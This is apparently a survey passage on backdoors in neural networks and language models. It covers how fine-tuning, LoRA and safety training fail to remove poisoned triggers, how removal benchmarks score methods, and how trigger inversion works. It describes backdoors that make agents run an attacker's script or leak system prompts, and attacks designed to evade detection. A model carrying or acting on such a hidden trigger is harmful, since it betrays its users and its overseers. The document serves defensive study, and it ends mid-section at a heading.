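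The weight edit's ASR ends up near 50% in all three models, even though the simple ratio makes it look very persistent, at 100% for two of them. For the other backdoors, the target was a fixed apology, which a clean model would hardly ever give in answer to a film review. The weight edit followed the set-up of an earlier paper. If its target was just one of the two sentiment labels, a clean model would also reach about 50%, and there would be no backdoor left. Cui and colleagues trained a clean control but report only its accuracy, not its ASR, which would settle the question.

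Clean performance belongs on the same plot as the attack success rate (ASR) because a model can lose a backdoor by getting worse at everything. When Cui and colleagues left SST-2 out of the second round of training, the ASR of the aligned trigger in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, but its accuracy on ordinary SST-2 reviews also fell, to 81%. Mixing clean SST-2 data back in raised accuracy to 88% and the ASR to 100%. The ASR probably fell to 67% because the model was forgetting the task in general, and the clean data that prevented this forgetting also preserved the backdoor.

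### Why ordinary training often misses the trigger

Training changes a weight only in so far as that weight affects the answers to the training examples. Take one layer of a network, which multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights W. For a single example, a training step with learning rate η changes the matrix by

ΔW = −η · g · aᵀ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. It points in the direction in which changing the output would increase the error fastest, and the minus sign makes the step go the other way. Now suppose that the trigger adds a vector v to the layer's input. The trigger's contribution to the output is Wv, and the training step changes that contribution by

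ΔW · v = −η · g · (aᵀv).

If ordinary inputs have no component in the direction of v, then aᵀv is zero, and training on them does not change the trigger's contribution, however large the errors on those examples.

In real networks, directions overlap, so aᵀv is small instead of zero. The contribution Wv also passes through later layers, which training changes too. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, even when the training data gives them no gradient. Any of these effects can weaken a backdoor, but they all depend on either weights that the backdoor shares with something else or the slow shrinkage of all weights.

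The same argument for the whole network predicts the shape of the curve. Let L_b be the loss on triggered examples with the target output, so that a low L_b means a strong backdoor. If further training moves the weights by δ, then approximately

change in L_b ≈ g_b · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g_b is the gradient of L_b and H describes how sharply L_b curves as the weights move. In a well-learned backdoor the target already has a probability close to 1, so g_b is close to zero and the curvature term decides the outcome. That term grows with the square of the distance, so moving the weights twice as far does four times the damage. The backdoor should therefore weaken little at first and then faster.

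The ASR exaggerates this pattern. If the model always gives its most probable answer, the ASR stays at 100% while the target's probability falls from 99% to 60%, then collapses once another answer becomes more probable. The ASR curve can therefore be flat even when the backdoor is about to fail. Recording the average log-probability of the target output at each checkpoint takes almost no extra compute and shows the decline early.

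Cui and colleagues chose the tokens of their aligned trigger so that the gradient for learning the backdoor pointed in a similar direction to the gradient for the clean task, measured at the output of the model's final layer. A step that improves the clean task then tends to strengthen the backdoor too. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.60 for the aligned trigger and 0.20 for the plain one. The aligned trigger kept its full ASR, while the plain trigger's ASR dropped to 70%.

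Cui and colleagues describe the plain trigger's gradients as misaligned, but a cosine of 0.20 is positive, so going by the gradient term alone, clean training should slightly strengthen this backdoor too. Their bound on the backdoor loss also has a second term that grows with the square of the update's size. A weak alignment may not offset that term, which would reconcile the result with the theory. Two triggers are too few to establish how persistence depends on the cosine.

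### Learning rate and length of training

A higher learning rate and a longer run both tend to move the weights further, so both should weaken a backdoor. The effect of longer training should level off once the model has learned the new task, because the errors are then small, which makes the gradients small, and extra passes through the data hardly move the weights.

Direct evidence for either prediction is scarce, because published tests usually report one learning rate and one training length. Cui and colleagues observed falls from 91% to 15% and from 77% to 29% for easy-to-learn tokens between the two rounds of training. These falls fit the prediction about length, but the data also changed between the rounds. A proper test would vary one setting at a time and plot the ASR against the distance the weights have moved. If the explanation is right, runs with different learning rates should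 lie roughly on one curve.

In MetaBackdoor, researchers trained a model on programming tasks to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from whoever deploys it, once the input reached about 64 tokens. The attack worked on all test prompts of 67 tokens or more. After they fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to about 40%. They conclude that fine-tuning may not reliably cleanse a compromised model, which is true, but it removed more than half of the effect here. The paper's default training is three passes at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with all weights trainable. The 40% was measured only at the end of fine-tuning, and without earlier checkpoints, nobody can tell whether the ASR had settled there or was still falling.

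### What the new data has in common with the old

Fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data can help a backdoor survive or help erase it. Similar data uses the same weights, which might speed up erasure, but a model that already does well on that data makes few errors and so receives small updates. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026), for example, a model trained on one set of reviews, with a backdoor, already classified 86% of a second set correctly before any fine-tuning on it. The backdoor's survival should depend less on similarity than on whether the new examples share features with the trigger and come with answers that contradict the target behaviour.

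The fine-tuning in the MetaBackdoor test probably trained the model on a task unrelated to the backdoor while also exposing it to the trigger. Other experiments in the same paper use news articles from this dataset that are longer than 95 tokens, well past the trigger length. Unless the experimenters filtered out such articles, the fine-tuning data contained many inputs that met the trigger condition but were paired with ordinary topic labels. The fall to 40% may therefore be little evidence of how well a length-triggered backdoor would survive fine-tuning on short texts.

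A separate MetaBackdoor experiment supports this reading. The experimenters added 100 ordinary examples that met the length condition and had correct answers to the data used to insert a backdoor. The ASR was only 78% for a trigger that required one exact length, but 95% for one that responded to any length above a threshold, presumably because 100 counterexamples cover less of a wide range of lengths.

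In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to seven billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. One backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, another made it repeat its prompt, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. The researchers then turned the models into chat assistants with clean instruction data and preference training. The backdoor for harmful requests did not persist, but the other two did, and the gibberish backdoor still worked on as many as 100% of triggered prompts.

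The attackers' harmful requests came from a public dataset of human preferences, and the safety training used preferred answers from the same dataset. The model was therefore trained to give good answers to the same kind of request, though without the trigger, whereas little in the clean data related to gibberish. The difference between the two backdoors is what one would expect from shared weights, but it is not conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues measured the attacks' success systematically only after the model had learned to chat. The harmful-request backdoor may have been weak from the start. The trigger also still had some effect, since a triggered harmful request produced incoherent text in their example from the largest model.

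### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA only adds a small correction to the original weights, so it should disturb a backdoor in them less than full fine-tuning does. Luong and Chen cite several earlier studies that found this. They argue that it happens mainly because the correction is too weak and points in unhelpful directions, whereas many researchers attribute it to LoRA's low rank, which limits the correction to a few directions.

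They analyse a simple linear classifier with backdoored weights W and a LoRA correction ΔW, so that the fine-tuned weights are W + sΔW for some scaling factor s. In their result, the correct label beats the backdoor's target on a triggered input when

s > (ρ_bd ÷ (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) · (σ_W ÷ σ_Δ).

Here

- σ_W and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W and ΔW, which measure the most that each matrix can stretch an input;
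- ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor, as a share of the strongest that W could contain;
- ρ_cl is how strongly the correction favours the right label on clean inputs;
- ρ_tr is how much the trigger can disturb that effect, and must be smaller than ρ_cl.

As a hypothetical example, if ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl is 0.4, ρ_tr is 0.2, and W's largest singular value is 20 times the correction's, the threshold is 2.5 × 20 = 50. Users typically set s near 1 or 2. In the language models that Luong and Chen examined, the correction's largest singular value was far below that of the original weights in every layer, so ordinary LoRA training rarely reaches the threshold.

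The formula gives a condition that is enough to defeat the backdoor, but it doesn't show that the backdoor survives below the threshold. The stated assumptions also make ρ_bd a lower bound on the backdoor's strength, while the conclusion needs an upper bound. Treating ρ_bd as the exact strength fixes this. Another limitation is that the analysis uses a linear classifier, which has no later layers where a small change could redirect the trigger's effect. Still, the analysis usefully predicts, as the low-rank account does not, that raising the rank of a LoRA correction without making it stronger should do little to remove a backdoor.

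Freezing part of the network should protect a backdoor for the same reason. In BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues reused the early layers of their backdoored US sign network for Swedish signs and retrained only the later ones. The trigger still lowered accuracy on the Swedish signs. Cui and colleagues tried a method that freezes some weights to preserve earlier skills. Their aligned trigger's ASR stayed at 100% and accuracy on reviews at 95%, but the model solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with about 46% after full fine-tuning.

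Full fine-tuning does not guarantee removal either. The same aligned trigger kept its full attack success rate when Cui and colleagues retrained every weight on clean reviews.

### The stage of insertion

If the gradient explanation is right, instruction tuning and safety training may not weaken a backdoor implanted during pre-training much, because they use far less data than pre-training and hardly ever include the trigger. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which implanted backdoors survived standard safety training.

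In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements for backdoors implanted during pre-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned up to 0.1% of the text to teach the models to run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's script. They then turned the models into agents that operate a computer through text commands, using three stages of training on clean data: fine-tuning on examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They repeated the main poisoned runs with three seeds and tested unpoisoned models at every size.

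Hu and colleagues used two triggers, a string of rare characters and any file path containing the word "anthropic". For the largest model and the more effective style of poisoned text, the success rates after each stage were:

| Trigger | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

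The models without poison never produced the command. The poisoned ones produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger.

These curves are nearly flat, so the later stages barely affected either backdoor. The large difference between the triggers already existed after the first clean stage. Before that stage, the ASR was low for both because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model learned the rare-character backdoor poorly during pre-training or lost most of it while learning to act as an agent. A simple before-and-after ratio is also useless here, because the ASR rose during clean training.

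The percentages are not comparable with those of Cui and colleagues because Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. If the attempts are independent, a score of 92.7% could reflect a success rate as low as about 8% per attempt. This method suits an attacker who needs only one success, but a tester who wants to see a backdoor fade should plot the rate per attempt, because the score over 32 attempts can stay high while that rate falls a long way.

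The success rate also rose with model size. For the file-path trigger, it was 13.1% in the smallest model and 51.9% and 92.7% in the larger ones. By contrast, Cui and colleagues found that plain-token triggers lasted better in their smallest model than in the larger ones, but the insertion had also worked less well in the larger models. To test directly whether the stage of insertion affects survival, researchers could insert the same backdoor into the same model at two different stages, check that it starts out equally strong in both cases, and then apply identical training.

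### Backdoors that wait for the user to adapt the model

In Yang, Wen and colleagues' *BadBone* (2026), the attacker designs an image classifier whose backdoor works only after the user adapts the classifier to a new task. The user keeps all the weights fixed and learns a visual prompt, which is a border of pixels added around every image. To prepare for this, the attacker alternates between learning such a border, as a user would, and training the network so that the trigger works in combination with it.

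For a ResNet50 network adapted to recognise ten kinds of object, the ASR was 98.66%, compared with 12.44% for a clean network adapted the same way. On the original task, without the border, the trigger produced the target label in 0.10% of cases, the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes. A low ASR in the model as downloaded is therefore weak evidence that it has no backdoor. The result does not show a backdoor surviving retraining, however, because the weights never change.

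One of Yang and colleagues' figures for the dormant state looks wrong. They report the same error rate on triggered images, 24.16%, for the clean ResNet50 and the backdoored one. But the backdoored network misclassifies about 28% of ordinary images, and adding a white square should not make it more accurate. Somebody should repeat the measurement before relying on the claim that the trigger alone has no effect.

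Yang and colleagues also tested a defence that changes the weights. It fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal patterns of attention. This training included neither the trigger nor a learned border. When they then adapted ResNet50 to the ten-object task again, its accuracy had fallen from 91.04% to 81.72%, but the ASR was 99.10%.

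## How removal methods are scored and benchmarked

A removal method can reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to zero by wrecking the model, so testers need other measures too. They should choose the measures, the test inputs and the rule for scoring outputs before trying any method, because someone who chooses afterwards can nearly always find a measure that makes their preferred method look good.

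### Six measures

Each measure in this table exposes a failure that the others can miss.

| Measure | How the tester computes it | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | Share of triggered inputs that still produce the target behaviour | The backdoor still works |
| Recovery rate | Share of triggered inputs that the model answers correctly | The trigger no longer produces the target behaviour but still ruins the answer |
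| Clean performance | Score on ordinary tasks without the trigger | The method has damaged the model's abilities |
| Accidental trigger rate | Share of untriggered inputs that produce the target behaviour | The target behaviour has spread to ordinary inputs |
| Change in refusal of harmful requests | Refusal rate after removal minus the rate before | The method has weakened the model's safety training |
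| KL divergence from the model before removal | Average difference between the two models' output probabilities on untriggered inputs | The model has changed in ways that the chosen tasks don't test |

The recovery rate can only be interpreted by comparing it with the model's score on the same inputs without the trigger. If the model answers 80% of those correctly, a recovery rate of 80% is a full recovery. When the backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests, the correct response to a harmful request that contains the trigger is a refusal.

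A model's clean performance can stay the same while its accidental trigger rate rises. Multiple-choice tests often compare only the probabilities of the listed options, so a model that has started apologising in ordinary conversation may score as well as before.

Many removal methods fine-tune the model on harmless data, which can still weaken its refusals of harmful requests. The tester should therefore record how often the model refuses harmful requests, and also how often it refuses harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look very safe.

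KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two probability distributions. For one position in a text it is

KL = Σ_y p_θ(y | x) · log [p_θ(y | x) ÷ p_θ′(y | x)],

where θ and θ′ are the parameters before and after removal, and y runs over every possible next token. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose a model gave "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10% before removal, and 60% and 40% afterwards. Its most probable answer is still "yes", so its accuracy has not changed, but the KL divergence is about 0.23. A large value need not mean damage, since the method may have repaired harm done during insertion.

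None of the six measures shows whether the backdoor has shifted to a different trigger or would return after a little more training, so both need separate tests.

### Two methods compared

Here is an invented example. A backdoor works on all 1,000 triggered test inputs, and two removal methods both leave clean performance unchanged. The methods produce these outputs on the triggered inputs:

| | Target output | Other wrong output | Correct output | ASR | Recovery rate |
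|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 20 | 930 | 50 | 2% | 5% |
| Method B | 60 | 50 | 890 | 6% | 89% |

Method A has the lower ASR, but after it is applied, the trigger still makes the model fail on 95% of inputs, so an attacker who only wants to disable the model can do so almost as well as before. Method B is better for most purposes, although it leaves three times as many target outputs. If each target output ran a malicious command, neither method would be good enough.

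Adding clean performance does not correct the ranking. *TrojanZoo* (2020), an early framework for comparing attacks and defences, measures the fall in ASR and the fall in clean accuracy separately. Researchers later merged the two into single scores. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) compares methods for image classifiers by their Defense Efficacy Rate (DER), which runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. The usual form of this score is

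DER = (1 + fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy) ÷ 2,

where a negative fall counts as zero. Method A gets 0.99 and method B gets 0.97. A method that does nothing gets 0.5. One that eliminates the target output while reducing clean accuracy from 90% to 10% gets 0.6, so by this score destroying a model is better than leaving it alone.

The TrojAI programme multiplies its two terms instead. Reese and colleagues define its score, called fidelity, as

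fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before] × [accuracy after ÷ accuracy before].

Multiplication lowers a ruined model's score more, but method A still scores higher, 0.98 to 0.94. Neither formula includes the recovery rate, so neither distinguishes a correct answer from a new kind of wrong answer.

### Scoring text

The same problem is harder to see in language models, where the tester often computes ASR by searching the output for a fixed string. Suppose the target is "I am sorry, but I can't do that." If the model writes "We are sorry, but we can't do that" after removal, the search finds nothing and the tester counts the removal as a success, although the user still gets no help.

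*If You Don't Understand It, Don't Use It* (2024) adds two graded measures to the exact match. One is the length of the matching text at the start of the two strings, as a share of the shorter string. It gives zero here because the first letters differ. The other uses the edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other:

similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the shorter string.

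Six changes turn the 32-character target into the new apology, so the similarity is 0.81, and the tester can see that most of the target remains.

This formula is also flawed because it can produce large negative scores. A perfect removal is meant to score zero, but a helpful answer ten times as long as the apology would score −8 or lower, unless the tester first cuts both texts to a similar length. In an average, one such answer would cancel out several surviving apologies. Dividing by the length of the longer string would keep every score between zero and one.

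String matching cannot recognise a refusal worded completely differently from the expected one. A person or another language model needs to sort the outputs into correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. If a model does the sorting, the tester needs to check a sample of its labels by hand. The same person or model should also score the answers to the same prompts without the trigger, since some of those answers will be poor too.

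String matching does more harm when researchers also use it to choose a method's settings, such as which layer of the network to edit. They may pick a layer because editing it changes the wording of the model's apology the most, even if editing another layer would restore useful answers.

### Early benchmarks

For years researchers tested their methods on their own backdoored models and with their own settings. According to *BackdoorBench* (2024), these differences and the difficulty of reproducing earlier work led to unfair comparisons and sometimes to false conclusions. BackdoorBench first appeared in 2022 as a shared set of attacks and defences with common code. The extended 2024 version reports 11,492 attack-defence pairings across four models, four datasets and five poisoning rates, and its website offers a leaderboard and a collection of models.

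The IEEE Trojan Removal Competition gave entrants full access to backdoored networks and scored their removal methods on clean accuracy, ASR and the recovery rate, which it called "poisoned accuracy". According to IEEE Computer Society's *A Competition to Strengthen AI Security* (2023), 44 teams made 1,706 submissions, and six teams beat the best published methods. The winners, from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, reached a recovery rate of 98.14% and an ASR of 0.12%. Assuming both figures come from the same inputs, the remaining 1.74% of triggered inputs got a wrong answer other than the attacker's target.

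The competition's organisers found that many classic methods overcorrect, removing things the model needs along with the target behaviour. The methods' inventors had not noticed because they did not usually measure recovery. Many methods also worked only on certain datasets or network designs, and the organisers advised against relying on one general approach for now. The IEEE Computer Society announced that the competition's models and attacks would become public as a benchmark.

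The term "poisoned accuracy" is easy to misread. In a table of removal results, Reese and colleagues use "poison accuracy" for the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label, so lower figures indicate better removal.

### BackdoorLLM

For language models, the broadest of these benchmarks is *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It covers eight attacks, seven scenarios, six models and seven defences in more than 200 experiments. The scenarios range from planted refusals to wrong answers in mathematics, and the models range from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2.

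Five of the attacks poison the fine-tuning data, and a sixth, BadEdit, edits the weights. The other two don't change the weights, so a removal method that repairs weights has nothing to repair. BadChain puts misleading worked examples in the prompt, and TA² adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs.

Li and colleagues tested the defences against only the five data-poisoning attacks, on one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used two scenarios, targeted refusal and jailbreaking, in which the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. One defence, which used GPT-4 to detect suspicious prompts, performed poorly. The table shows the mean ASR for the other six defences.

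| Defence | Targeted refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Storing the weights at four-bit precision | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Pruning half the weights | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW, which trains the model's layers to behave consistently | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens during generation | 0.1% | 42.2% |

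The 84.2% in the first row corrects the paper's table of defence results, which gives the jailbreaking ASR before any defence as 96.1%. The five figures averaged to get 96.1% also appear in the table of attack results, but under sentiment misclassification. The jailbreaking figures in that table average 84.2%. The paper also reports that some defences raised the ASR, which is true only if these lower figures are the baseline.

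Measured against the correct baseline, only one of the six defences, CleanGen, weakened the jailbreaking backdoor, and it leaves the backdoor in the weights. The other five had no measurable effect. Their results differed from the baseline by a point or two, which is well within chance because Li and colleagues set aside only 120 harmful requests for testing. Using the wrong baseline makes all six defences seem to weaken the backdoor by at least ten points.

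Li and colleagues suggest that a backdoor that produces a fixed apology is easy to remove because the trigger always leads to the same words, whereas a jailbreak backdoor leads to a different answer each time. They also suspect that fine-tuning weakens the model's safety training, which would raise the attack success rate even if the method weakened the backdoor. The benchmark does not report how often defended models refuse harmful requests without the trigger, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

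It does give that rate for undefended models, and the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct show that ASR can mean little without a control. With the trigger present, the backdoored versions complied with 88.9% of harmful requests on average, but the original Mistral, which had no backdoor, complied with 83.2%. A perfect removal, judged against the original, would therefore lower the ASR by less than six points. Without the trigger, the backdoored versions complied with only 57.6% of requests, because their training data included refusals. If the aim is for the model to treat triggered requests like untriggered ones, the target ASR is 57.6%.

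### TrojAI's closed server

Public benchmarks let researchers adjust a method until it does well on the test models. TrojAI's test teams prevented this by keeping their test models secret. For most rounds, they published a training set and withheld a test set and a further holdout set. They built 19,264 models in total for the programme's datasets, about half of them with backdoors, and the largest had nine billion parameters.

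The competing research teams submitted their programs in containers, files that hold a program and everything it needs to run. The standards institute NIST ran them on its own server, in a virtual machine with no network connection. Reese and colleagues preferred this to sending out the test models, because teams could have studied the models by hand and the goal was automatic methods. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours.

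In the removal rounds, which TrojAI calls mitigation rounds, a program received a model, sometimes with a few data samples, but no information about whether the model had a backdoor. The program returned a repaired model and could add steps that filtered or altered inputs. The test team then ran the result on clean and triggered data it had withheld. If the model never had a backdoor, the first factor of the fidelity score counts as 1, so the score measures only how much performance the model lost. This penalises methods that damage healthy models, which matters because a real defender often doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor.

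The best image results that Reese and colleagues describe came from PSMA, a separate network developed at the research institute SRI. It examines a classifier's internal activations and either rejects a suspicious input or corrects the activations. The correcting version left an attack success rate of 7% and kept clean accuracy at 96% or more. Its fidelity was 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both), compared with 0.52 for simple pruning.

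These scores are high, but PSMA doesn't remove a backdoor from the weights. Its developers also trained it on 288 networks, half of them with known patch-trigger backdoors, and gave it 300 clean reference images. In a separate test, replacing those images with images from another domain raised the ASR from 18% to 29%. The rejecting version, with a fidelity of 0.79, also shows a weakness in the metric, which counts an attack as defeated when the system refuses to classify the input, even though the user gets no answer.

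The language-model round used 21 hidden test models, and teams had only two to train on. For accuracy it used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The leaderboard lists seven entries, five of which appear here:

| Entry | Mean ASR left | Mean MMLU score | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.52 |
| Second-highest fidelity | 58.6% | 52.3% | 0.51 |
| NIST's example program | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.45 |
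| Lowest ASR | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |
| Lowest fidelity | 58.3% | 23.4% | 0.22 |

The winning entry still left the backdoors working about two-thirds of the time. The entry with the lowest attack success rate reduced its models to guessing on MMLU, where random answers score 25% because each question has four options. It still received 0.30 because the formula treats a score of 25% as a large part of the original ability, though it reflects none. Subtracting 25 percentage points from both MMLU scores would fix this.

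The fidelity scores are less impressive than they look. The leaderboard's separate MMLU averages for backdoored and clean models imply that 12 of the 21 models had backdoors and nine did not. If fidelity is an average over all 21, which fits the published scores, a program that returned every model unchanged would score 1 on each clean model and 0 on each backdoored one. Its average would be 0.43, higher than three of the seven entries and not far below the winning score. Reporting the mean for backdoored models separately from the damage to clean ones would have made the weakness of the removal methods obvious.

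### Overfitting to the training models

TrojAI's test teams also checked whether detectors, which judge if a model has a backdoor, had learned general signs of a backdoor or only the peculiarities of the models they had trained on. In an image round from February 2021, they ran the detectors on the training, test and holdout models. The detectors often did better on the training models than on the other two sets, a sign of overfitting. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the round.

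In the one round that Reese and colleagues checked, the teams' results were not clearly better on the test models than on the holdout models, so the teams don't seem to have worked out the secret test set through repeated submissions.

Many detectors did much worse when the testers ran them on models from neighbouring image rounds. One team's detector did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on the models from August 2020 and February 2021, although all three rounds used the same kind of task. Some later detectors worked well on more of the rounds.

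Removal programs could overfit in the same way, especially those that learn from a collection of backdoored models, as PSMA does. Neither mitigation round had a holdout set, so the testers could not have repeated the full comparison for those rounds.

### How a benchmark can mislead

A benchmark with many attacks may contain few kinds of trigger. BackdoorLLM's five data-poisoning attacks use only three strings: "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". One of the five picks a string at random for each prompt, and another inserts all three. TrojAI's text rounds used words and short phrases as triggers, and Reese and colleagues write that they did not explore triggers that affect a whole text the way a colour filter affects a whole image. So neither benchmark covers triggers based on style or sentence structure.

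The attacks in a benchmark may also be weaker than those a method claims to stop. In BackdoorLLM, the year trigger steered the sentiment of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers on only 5% of triggered prompts before any defence. In one test, BadEdit's trigger raised the corresponding rate in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 44% to 51%, so neither model had much of a backdoor to remove. Even a strong attack may be too easy a test if its designer knew nothing about the defence. Reese and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a heuristic defence can easily break it, and a fixed list of older attacks cannot test for that.

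Researchers can also tune a method on the attacks used to test it. One of BackdoorLLM's defences changes the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its next token. Li and colleagues searched temperatures from 0 to 3 and chose 0.5 for jailbreaking and 3 for targeted refusal. A defender who does not know the target behaviour could not make that choice. Tuning the temperature for each task also makes the comparison unfair to CROW, which used one setting for both. Tuning on some attacks and testing on others, with different triggers and targets, would avoid both problems.

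A temperature of 3 would probably make the model useless as well. A token that is 1,000 times as likely as another at the normal temperature of 1 is only 10 times as likely at 3. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, the model will often pick a senseless one. The ASR for targeted refusal fell to 18% at this setting, quite possibly because the model could no longer complete a sentence, including a refusal. Li and colleagues' other measure, perplexity, did not change. They presumably computed it on fixed text from the model's unaltered probabilities, so it would not reflect damage that occurs only during generation. The recovery rate would have shown this damage.

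Averages over different attacks can hide a method's weak points. In BackdoorLLM, fine-tuning left a mean attack success rate of 38% for targeted refusal, but results ranged from 8.5% for the year trigger to 70% for "BadMagic". The year trigger had worked on only 55% of prompts before fine-tuning, which also lowered the mean. An attacker who knows the defence will choose the trigger it handles worst, so 70% is closer to what a defender should expect.

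## Recovering an unknown trigger

The most precise removal methods, such as Kim and colleagues' NEEDLE, train a model to ignore a specific trigger, so a defender who does not know the trigger has to recover it first. A recovered trigger is also the best evidence that a model has a backdoor.

The usual way to recover an unknown trigger is trigger inversion, which means working backwards from a model's behaviour to find an input pattern that acts as the trigger. This works fairly well on image classifiers when the trigger is a small patch. It is much harder on language models, where most successes so far involve triggers that are short fixed strings.

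### Neural Cleanse

Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. Making a classifier without a backdoor label every picture as a stop sign would require painting over a large part of each picture, but a small sticker is enough if the classifier has a backdoor with that label as its target. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the trigger as a shortcut from the true label to the target label.

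The defender does not know the target, so the method tries every class in turn. For each class t it searches for a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern Δ, which supplies the replacement colours. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

computed pixel by pixel. The search minimises

average over images of [−log p_θ(t | x′)] + λ · (sum of the mask values).

The first term is small when the altered images get label t, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the image. The number λ sets the balance between them. Since pixel values vary continuously, the defender can improve the mask and pattern by gradient descent, as training does with weights. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses λ = 0.02 and adds a small penalty for ragged masks. It takes up to 300 steps per class and stops early once the target's average probability reaches 99%.

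An outlier test then looks for a class with an abnormally small mask. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the search produces masks of these sizes, in pixels:

98, 105, 92, 110, 101, 95, 104, 99, 107, 16.

The median is 100. The distances from it are 2, 5, 8, 10, 1, 5, 4, 1, 7 and 84, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 5. The anomaly index of a class is

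distance from the median ÷ (1.4826 × MAD),

where the constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. The last class scores 84 ÷ 7.4 = 11.3, far above the usual threshold of 2, while the class with 92 pixels scores 1.1. Using medians matters here. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the last class would score below 3, because its own tiny mask inflates the standard deviation.

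*Towards A Critical Evaluation* misreads the threshold when it puts the chance that a model with an index above 2 has a backdoor at more than 95%. If mask sizes follow a normal distribution, a given class in a clean model has about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. With ten classes, the chance that at least one does is about 20%. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are among the models the defender scans.

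### False triggers and missed ones

Some clean classes have small masks too. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The pattern looked like an airplane and made the model classify images as airplanes, although nobody had planted a trigger for that class. The paper also notes that the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

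The outlier test assumes that the backdoor's mask is much smaller than the others. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) applied a similar test to every pair of source and target classes, with a threshold of 7. The test caught most attacks but missed those that slightly warp the whole image, because clean pairs also produced small triggers under these attacks. It also missed a patch attack in which every class had its own target.

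Reese and colleagues describe work on several of these problems by researchers in the TrojAI programme. One method, Ex-Ray, compares the features that a recovered trigger changes with the features that already distinguish the two classes. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger is probably natural. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse improved its accuracy by 25%. UNICORN searches for a transformation of the image along with the mask and pattern, so it can also recover triggers such as colour filters.

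Running time was another obstacle. In one object-detection round, Neural Cleanse and similar scanners needed about 50 hours per model on average, but the limit was 10 minutes. They were slow because the search had to cover positions and objects as well as classes. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the positions where the target's probability was already rising.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to resist inversion. Gradient search succeeds partly because inputs close to the trigger already affect the model, so the gradient can guide the search toward the trigger. The GRASP attack evades gradient-based inversion by changing how the model responds to inputs near the trigger. Some backdoors have been proved undetectable under cryptographic assumptions.

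### From pixels to text

A search for a trigger can make a pixel slightly redder, but it cannot move the word "cat" slightly toward "dog", because the result would not be a word. The gradient can suggest a direction for changing a token's embedding, but the real token nearest to the result may behave quite differently. Trying every possibility is feasible only for the shortest triggers, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens.

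Two TrojAI methods let the search adjust text gradually, as it can adjust the pixels of an image. PICCOLO replaces each unknown word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. DBS starts from a mixture of all tokens and slowly forces it towards a single one. PICCOLO reached a detection score of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect, on classifiers such as those that label reviews as positive or negative.

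Those models have only a few possible answers, so the defender can try each one as the target. A chat model's target could be any sentence, or a loosely defined behavior such as writing insecure code, so the defender has no set of classes whose mask sizes can be compared.

BAIT, another TrojAI method, searches for the backdoor's target output instead of its trigger. During poisoning, the model learns to predict each word of the target sentence from the words before it. If the target is "You are stupid!", a tester can append "You" to ordinary prompts and check whether "are" gets an unusually high probability across all of them. BAIT repeats this with every token in the vocabulary as the possible first word. This can find a fixed sentence, but it doesn't recover the trigger, and it makes little sense for a backdoor whose output changes with each request.

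### Detection scores in TrojAI

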